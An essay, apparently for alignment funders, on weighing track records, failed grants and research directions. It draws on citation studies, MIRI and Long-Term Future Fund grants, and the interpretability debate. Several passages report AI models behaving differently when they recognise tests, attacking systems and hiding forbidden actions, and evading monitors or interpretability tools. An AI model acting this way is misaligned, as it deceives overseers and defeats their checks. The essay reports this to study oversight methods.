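A physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they publish. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found this in the records of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career rather than late because they publish more papers then.

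This is a reason to overlook a bad run, because several little-cited papers in a row don't mean a scientist's best work is over. But the same team found that some scientists' papers are consistently cited more than others'. In their model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p, where p is the luck of picking a promising project and Q is a factor specific to the scientist. Everyone draws p from the same distribution, and each scientist's Q stays constant. The team estimated Q by averaging the natural logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting 0.92, and exponentiating the result. A scientist with twenty papers that each received ten citations has a Q of about 4. If one of those papers had received 1,000 citations instead, Q would rise only to about 5.

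Q was fairly stable over a career. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least fifty papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Q was also better than total citations or number of papers at picking out Nobel laureates.

The figures from Sinatra and colleagues imply that luck, p, accounts for about 82% of the variation in citations between individual papers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and Q for 18%. Q and luck contribute about equally to the variation in five-paper averages, and Q accounts for about 82% of the variation in twenty-paper averages. Sinatra and colleagues report that twenty papers are enough to estimate Q to within 10%, but the spread of luck in their model suggests an error nearer 20%. Few applicants for alignment grants have written twenty papers of any kind.

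Q does matter for someone looking for hits, though. If the team's fitted curves are right, each paper by a scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average has about a 1.8% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with about 0.1% for a scientist one standard deviation below. Publishing more doesn't make up for a low Q. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers to expect a best paper with 30 citations, whereas a scientist with a Q of 10 and the same output could expect one with 250. This is a problem for people who would ignore an idea generator's average and wait for an exceptional success, because in these data the exceptional successes came mostly from people with good averages.

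However, the model may be unfair to idea generators, because it gives every scientist the same spread of luck and so can't describe someone whose papers are unusually uneven. The team did show that citation counts divided by Q follow nearly the same curve for everyone, but they pooled all the scientists with the same Q, which could hide a few very uneven ones. They also left out people who quit early. Q measures influence rather than whether the claims were true, and it might reflect the quality of a scientist's university as much as their ability.

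*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation of citation records that doesn't rely on talent. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations gain more. A funder can use a record to predict citations whether talent or copying explains it. But if copying does, the record may show little about the quality of the work, which matters to a funder who wants good ideas.

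The random timing also has exceptions. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's biggest successes tend to come close together, so a recent success may be a better predictor than an old one. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the timing was random among scientists in general but not among academics around the time they received tenure. Job incentives may therefore affect when people do their best work, and a grant's terms could too.

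### Counting attempts as well as failures

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thinks failures are the price of originality. In his theory, an idea is creative if it is unlikely to occur to people, useful, and surprisingly so. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, writes this as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the chance that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the scientist knew its usefulness beforehand. This p is unrelated to the luck in Sinatra's model. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32.

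Because the three parts multiply, an idea that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall, and high scores are rare. If each part were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, only about 3% of ideas would score above 0.5. Simonton concludes that scientists who want more creative ideas must risk having proportionately more uncreative ones. Since they can't know in advance which ideas are useful, they also need a separate step to test their ideas.

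He has also proposed that a work's average odds of success don't depend on how many works the scientist produces. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, tested a version of this on fifty eminent American neurosurgeons. A straight line through the origin predicted the surgeons' citations from their number of papers better than a more flexible line did, as one would expect if average citations per paper neither rose nor fell with the number of papers.

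If that is right, a funder should count attempts as well as failures. Someone with five successes in 25 attempts has the same success rate as someone with one in five, despite having failed 20 times rather than four. The funder should be more confident in the first person's rate because it rests on more evidence. *And, not or* found a similar pattern within careers. When members of the US National Academy of Sciences published more papers in a year, their best paper tended to do better and their worst to do worse, while the average stayed about the same.

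Even if odds are equal on average, they can differ between individuals. Six of the fifty neurosurgeons had clearly higher citation rates per paper than nearly all the others. An older ranking had put one surgeon among the ten most creative, but he fell to near the bottom once Forthmann and Dumas adjusted for how much he had published. All fifty were eminent, so the study can't show how often people with very low rates ever succeed.

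Simonton's theory is a good reason not to hold the number of failures against a productive person, but it gives little reason to ignore a low success rate, because in his account bad ideas accompany good ones but don't predict them.

### Narrow rejections

Some researchers have a weak record because funders turned them down. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists who applied for the main NIH research grant between 1990 and 2005, and compared those who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. The two groups were similar beforehand, but the winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

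Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near misses and the winners published about as many papers, but over the next five years 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The gap was similar in the following five years. The near misses did this with about $270,000 less NIH money each in the first five years.

The team estimated that one near miss also raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6%. If the weaker scientists left, the rest would look better without having improved. To test this, the team removed winners who had published few hits and many other papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The scientists who had narrowly missed were still ahead, so the team thought that failure had probably taught them something or made them work harder.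 Other explanations the team tested, including new collaborators and changes of topic, did not account for the gap.

Counting everyone who started makes the advantage smaller. Near misses had a 21% higher hit rate per paper, but about 11% fewer of them stayed active. If the extra people who left had published nothing afterwards, the near-miss group would have had only about 7% more hits per original applicant.

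Wang, Jones and Wang studied applicants who narrowly missed NIH funding. Reviewers had judged their proposals almost as good as the funded ones, and scores that close to the funding line are nearly uninformative, so the rejections were not a sign of bad ideas. The result is a good reason to ignore an applicant's narrow rejections, though it is sometimes read more broadly as evidence that failure predicts success. It is much weaker evidence about an applicant whose funded projects came to nothing, and the team couldn't say how far its findings applied beyond near misses.

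### The MIRI grants

Nobody has studied alignment careers in this way, and the field has few long ones. The best-documented test of backing unusual ideas from people with a weak conventional record is Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 and made technical research its main work in 2013. MIRI concentrated on what it called Agent Foundations, highly theoretical work on how a reliable reasoning system should behave. One problem it worked on was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove.

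In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper a notable exception. Open Philanthropy thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years.

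The advisers also doubted that the agenda mattered much, and thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If so, the bad reviews were not evidence that the programme was poor, since a good one would have received them too. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the research.

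Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It wasn't sure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic. It also valued having people in the field who expected standard approaches to fail. And MIRI had been writing about how to give AI systems the right values since 2001, when very few others gave the problem much attention. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI credit for this one very good early call, much as Alexander recommends, but let MIRI's later record limit the amount.

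A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. It said the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

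The reviewer may have been right, but a funder who consults enough reviewers will usually find one who loves the work. If each of twelve reviewers independently had a 10% chance of loving an unremarkable result, the chance that at least one would love it is 72%. The 2017 review was stronger evidence than this suggests because of who wrote it, and because logical induction was newer work that the outside reviewers in 2016 hadn't seen.

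In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, and it saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before. The three grants came to about $6.9 million.

In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the project began in 2017 and was separate from the research that the reviewers had read in 2016. It aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built by today's training methods. MIRI kept most of it private, so outsiders couldn't judge its progress. Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support and could pay for either programme. MIRI was still pleased with some of its public theoretical work, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism,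 a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The cause matters to a funder deciding whether to back the same people again, since failing at an impossible problem isn't evidence against the researchers' ability, though it may be evidence against their choice of problem. MIRI gave up on the project partly because progress was too slow for the time it thought was left before very powerful AI. By 2024, it was putting policy and communications ahead of research because it thought the whole field was very unlikely to succeed in time (MIRI, 2024).

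The case fits the view that people with unimpressive results will keep getting them. A hits-based funder should also expect it, because a project with a 10% chance of great success and one with a 1% chance will both usually fail. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure. Funders who treat such announcements only as a mark against the researchers will discourage others from making them.

### What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

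A larger sample comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of grants from two rounds, at least two years after they were paid. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
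| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing, though he thought it might be the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. If all six grants with little information had succeeded, 74% of the grants would have met expectations.

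Sempere noticed that grantees who already had experience of the work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. One grant he counted as a success went to Robert Miles, who made videos about AI alignment and whose average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 after the grant. Sempere suggested that people might first do the work for free to show that they can do it, and get paid later. He recognised drawbacks, most obviously that only some people can afford to work for nothing.

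Sempere's findings are the closest thing to direct evidence that track records predict results in alignment funding, but the evidence isn't strong. He made quick searches of Google and two forums, mostly without contacting anyone. When he did, some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. His method therefore favoured people with visible output, who are also more likely to have a visible record. He didn't publish separate figures for experienced and inexperienced grantees, and his sample included non-research projects such as videos and a community centre.

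He also categorized each grant by comparing it with what he thought the Fund expected, so a modest project that went to plan ranks above a very ambitious one that fell somewhat short, even if the ambitious one was worth more.

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers who wanted to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Alex Zhu, the manager who wrote up all three, called their research directions promising and said of each, in nearly the same words, that he would "learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him". One had been Zhu's co-founder at a software company, which Zhu disclosed. He described their work in start-ups, mathematics or other sciences but no earlier results in alignment. MIRI researchers were to assess the grantees' work, so the Fund was relying on an organisation whose own research other funders found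 hard to assess.

A conversation may provide some check on how well someone thinks, but Zhu did not indicate how often the people who impressed him went on to do good work. Without that information, it is unclear whether his approval belongs in the second row of the table at the start of this section or nearer the first.

Oliver Habryka, another manager, gave fuller reasons for funding Alex Turner, then a doctoral student. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early, and devised a way to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka funded him because of the way he worked. He thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to solve the main problems of alignment and wrote that the grant was not an endorsement of it, though he also relied on other researchers who liked the research. Turner finished the doctorate and later did alignment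 research at Google DeepMind, so the judgement seems to have been good.

Habryka looked for signs of a good process in someone too new to have many results. A funder can check whether applicants ask for criticism or correct their mistakes long before it can check whether their theories are true. For two other applicants, he made up for his limited knowledge by keeping the grant small or planning to look more closely if they reapplied, which is a simple form of staged funding.

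None of these write-ups gave a probability of success, so Sempere could examine the grantees' results but not how well the managers had judged the risks.

### When ideas are cheap

AI systems can also propose research ideas, and Resolution's $160 million award is partly a bet that they will be useful in alignment. Suppose a system produces 10,000 ideas and 1% are good. The reviewer from the start of this section would approve 80 good ideas and 990 bad ones. At two hours per idea, the reading alone would take one person about ten years. Another 10,000 ideas would double the work and leave the proportion of bad ideas among those approved unchanged. Cutting the share of bad ideas wrongly approved from 10% to 1% would remove 891 of the 990. When ideas are this easy to produce, a funder gains more from better checks than from more ideas.

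Proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof regardless of the author's track record, whether the author is a person or an AI system. A judge would still have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system. Funders could measure an AI system's record much faster than a person's by running it on thousands of problems with known answers. But its developer might replace it within months, and a good success rate on solved problems may not carry over to the unsolved ones that alignment researchers care about most.

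## Whether alignment depends on its best results or on its worst

How much a funder should worry about bad ideas depends on how much damage they can do. On the blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes two kinds of problem. In a weak-link problem, the worst contributions decide the outcome. Food safety is one, because a single poisonous product can kill people even if all the others are safe. In a strong-link problem, the best contributions decide it and the bad ones hardly matter. Music is one, because listeners play what they like and ignore the rest. *A model of strong link science and peer review*, a forum post, contrasts a javelin competition, where only the longest throw counts, with an obstacle course that a team hasn't finished until its weakest member crosses the line.

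Whether alignment depends on its best results or on its worst matters to funders because variable work helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Suppose careful researchers always produce work worth 5, while erratic ones are equally likely to produce work worth 1 or 9. Both average 5. If a funder pays for five pieces of erratic work, the chance of at least one 9 is 31 in 32, and so is the chance of at least one 1. A funder who will use only the best piece should pay the erratic researchers, and one who has to rely on all five should pay the careful ones.

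Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem. Biologists once believed that sperm cells contained tiny people, but this did no lasting harm because better theories survived and worse ones didn't. He therefore regards peer review as a weak-link remedy that removes the best work along with the worst. He sees little value even in large replication projects, because he thinks most of the studies they check don't matter. But his claim is about the long run, and he concedes that worse ideas can use up resources and that sorting good from bad can take longer than a human lifetime.

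One of his readers, who uses research papers at work, replied that some problems depend on the average quality of research. A friend of the reader's, a doctor, had complained that the research behind prescribing some very common drugs was weak, despite hundreds of papers on them. People who act on research need most of it to be sound.

Searching for alignment methods is a strong-link problem. If twenty groups look for a way to control superhuman AI and one finds it, the other nineteen have mostly lost time and money. Deciding whether to release a model is a weak-link problem. The developer's safety argument may depend on its tests detecting dangerous behaviour, the model behaving the same way in use as in tests, and a monitor catching what the tests missed. If all three have to hold, even an excellent test can't make up for a model that behaves differently in use.

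Mastroianni's medical example helps explain why alignment researchers disagree about standards. A patient who needs a routine procedure wants a competent doctor and is glad that doctors need licences, while a patient with a terminal illness has no use for an average doctor and may want to try anything. Researchers who expect current methods to work if applied carefully resemble the first patient, and those who expect the methods to fail resemble the second. But the comparison doesn't hold for decisions about release. A dying patient who takes a useless drug loses little, whereas a developer who trusts a useless method may release a system it would otherwise have held back. Even people who favour long shots in research should therefore want strict standards for safety claims.

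### An idea, a lead and an assurance

A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 can be judged by either standard, depending on how people use it. A language model represents its internal state as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

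When the method was only an idea, it just had to be promising and testable, but it soon became a source of leads. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method's descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. Signs of this appeared in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts and in under 1% of real-world use. The team checked its case studies with independent methods, and anyone else who uses the descriptions for leads can do the same. A false lead wastes some of an auditor's time, so a method that is often wrong can still be useful, much as an unreliable source of ideas can.

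Suppose a developer went further and argued that a model had no hidden aims because the descriptions never mentioned any. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on this use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Nanda is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the method misses hidden aims. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and the method gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the method detects 80% of such aims, but only to about 7% if it detects 30%.

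Nobody knows the detection rate for future models, and the design of this method makes it hard to estimate. Training rewards descriptions that the second copy can decode, whether or not a human would understand them correctly. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* quotes the developers' warning that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

Fraser-Taliente's team tested the method on a model that had been trained to misbehave, and AI agents using the descriptions investigated it better than agents without them. To support an assurance, researchers would need to run many more such tests with many kinds of hidden aim, including some on models trained to evade the method, and publish the cases the method missed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that tools for translating activations into text already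 form the basis of monitors the company runs, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

### What a failed bet can cost

The fifty-grant example treated a failed grant as worth nothing, but some failures do harm. If each failure did about 0.53 units of harm, the average value of a risky grant would fall from 1.5 units to 1, the same as a safe grant. The average would fall just as far if only one failure in twenty did harm, but that failure did 10.5 units of it.

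Safety research might do harm by making AI systems more capable. People who worry about this often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and companies now use it to make commercial products more useful. People disagree about whether it did more good than harm, but any harm came from its success. A funder therefore can't avoid this danger by choosing projects that are more likely to work, and has to think about who would use the result.

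Failed research can also give people misplaced confidence. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported that parts of its brain were responding, because the analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten false alarms can be expected. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that AI researchers have the same problem. Several popular methods give plausible explanations even of neural networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

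Méloux's team wants researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. Funders could start by asking every team with a new interpretability method to run it on an untrained network and publish the result. The test would cost little and would not require a good track record.

The third cost is researchers' time, which is at the centre of the dispute over interpretability.

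### What became of earlier directions

Mastroianni's argument relies on good ideas surviving and bad ones fading. A hand-compiled dataset released in July 2026 allows a rough look at whether that has happened in AI safety. It sorts 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, into 18 directions.

The most striking change is in work on foundations and strategy, which includes MIRI's mathematical research, studies of how to teach AI systems human values, and forecasting. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026 because the rest of the field grew. The number of recorded events in this category stayed roughly the same, with six of nine in the first period and about five of 82 (excluding grants) in the last, even though the last period is much shorter.

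Reinforcement learning from human feedback had the opposite history. Preprints matching its keywords rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, though the search also covered related methods. Over the same years it went from a distinct safety topic to ordinary engineering. Its predecessor, reward modelling, has no recorded event after 2017, so someone looking only at the events would think the direction had been abandoned.

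Research areas have also differed widely in how many papers they produce per dollar of grant money. Interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants but produced about 37 times as many papers as the field's average ratio of papers to money would predict. Governance produced fewer than that ratio would predict. These comparisons are weak evidence about whether interpretability is short of money, because the grants leave out salaries at AI companies, where much of the research happens, and investments such as the $50 million that the interpretability company Goodfire raised.

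The dataset has other limits, most of which its author acknowledges. The event counts include only what the author found and recorded, and the author searched recent years more thoroughly. Keyword searches pick up irrelevant papers, and the explanations of why directions rose or fell are the author's interpretation. The research milestones for 2024 and 2025 came from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry. They tried to include early and illegible work, but wrote that they mostly failed and instead captured work that could already fill a paper. The dataset is therefore likely to miss much of the work of unusual applicants without publications.

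Even a complete record wouldn't show whether an idea faded because it was wrong or because people stopped funding it. Mastroianni's optimism depends on the first reason being much more common than the second.

### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability is a better test because the people who bet on it have argued publicly about whether it succeeded. Its ambitious version aims to explain fully how a neural network works. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant already thought that existing work was far from useful and left much of models' performance unexplained, but added that it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail.

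In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a model's activations as a small number of active "features" in the hope that each will match one concept. The team measured progress by how accurately the features rebuilt the activations, but when the scores improved, it couldn't say what the improvement meant.

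One team learned more about sparse autoencoders from concrete tasks. It had expected detectors built from their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In a separate case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it recognised them as tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations that went with this recognition. When the team subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. After years of effort by the field, sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

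Google DeepMind now wants researchers to choose a task on today's models as a proxy for a problem they expect with future ones, and to judge every method by its results on that task. It suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks before a project has to show early evidence that it might work. The team still calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and can't rule out that it will succeed.

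*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written soon afterwards by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the larger goal. Its author compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Without knowing why the fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working, and future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones. The author also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The author's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in specially trained models rather than existing ones. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest tests.

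One reader objected that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb so much of the detail of the world, and that anything less is pragmatic interpretability under another name. That reader still wanted most of the ambitious agendas in the portfolio. Another thought pragmatic methods were limited because developers who act on a warning signal put pressure on models to hide it. A deeper understanding might be harder to hide from.

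In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on Braun's post, judged the bet a bad one. He thought that this work had taken up too much of the field's researchers' time and that the atmosphere of ambition had made the research worse. He wished that people had become pragmatic earlier or been much more careful in claiming progress. Shlegeris works on a competing approach, which tries to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned, so he may rate the alternatives highly. But he did not oppose ambition in general, and was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work.

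The best answer to Shlegeris came a few months later from Goodfire. Researchers had long known that some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it, and sparse autoencoders were a tool for doing that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most networks were never tangled in this way.

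His evidence includes an old image model in which almost no last-layer neurons made sense. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons' roles amount to one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

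Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also works for a company whose business is interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't check whether the findings hold for leading companies' private designs, though some findings probably do. The post adds that the field wanted to predict bad behaviour in new situations, which is harder than naming what a neuron usually responds to.

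If Cammarata is right, the ambitious goal may be closer than Shlegeris supposed, but Shlegeris is also right that time was wasted. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it. He says it was the only example he ever saw, and he knows of no second published one. Much of the field still accepted the explanation and built tools around it for years. This is a weak-link failure in what Mastroianni would call a strong-link search, because one bad result did damage once many people relied on it. Mastroianni's indifference to replication looks least convincing here, since an early attempt to find a second example might have taken a few months.

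### Whether slow work can pay off in time

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had contributed more than any other to the ambitious programme, announced that it was now focusing on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change more to developments in AI systems than to disappointment with the programme. Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading their output.

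METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold in 18 months, the far end of Anthropic's window. In Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's data, highly novel papers took about four years to become more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations. Four years at METR's rate is more than thirteen doublings, or growth of about 10,000-fold. The trend can't be relied on that far ahead, but a funder who expected even a fraction of that growth would have reason to doubt that a slowly recognised idea will be useful in time.

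However, research can be useful before it is recognized. Citations take years partly because other researchers have to find a paper and build on it. A funder who pays for the first test along with the idea, as PIBBSS does, doesn't have to wait for them. If AI agents run the test, the fast AI progress that makes slow research look hopeless could also speed that research up somewhat.

The two interpretability camps are closer on deadlines than their rhetoric suggests. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five. A supporter of the ambitious programme, replying to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thought a direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. The camps disagree mainly about whether research should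 have to succeed at practical tasks along the way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that when a team pursues both understanding and better scores, the scores tend to become the only visible progress. Google DeepMind recognises a related danger. A lie detector that catches only open admissions would do very well on a test made of open admissions but fail against a strategic liar.

The main argument for slow work is that it could be critical if current methods fail, which is the reason Ryan Kidd gave for backing PIBBSS. Companies already have strong reasons to improve the methods they use. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were working on training models to behave better, compared with 10 to 50 on removing dangerous knowledge from them. One more person adds little to the larger group, and all of that group's work would fail together if its whole approach broke down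 with more capable systems. Henry reports that Nanda doubts any current line of research, including his own, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

But a neglected direction helps only if several things happen together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods fail, a 25% chance that the slow work would then be ready in time, and a 10% chance that it would succeed. The chance that it makes the difference is 1%. If AI researchers raised the chance of being ready in time to 75%, the overall chance would triple to 3%. These figures are invented, and the slow work may be less likely to be ready in the cases where it is needed, because current methods are most likely to fail if capabilities jump suddenly, which is when slow work has the least time.

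A funder who accepts this argument should prefer neglected directions whose next steps AI systems could speed up. As soon as thousands of hours of AI labour became available, they could go into a theory that people can state precisely and test in small models, but not into a direction that depends on one person's judgement, with nothing written down for others to check.
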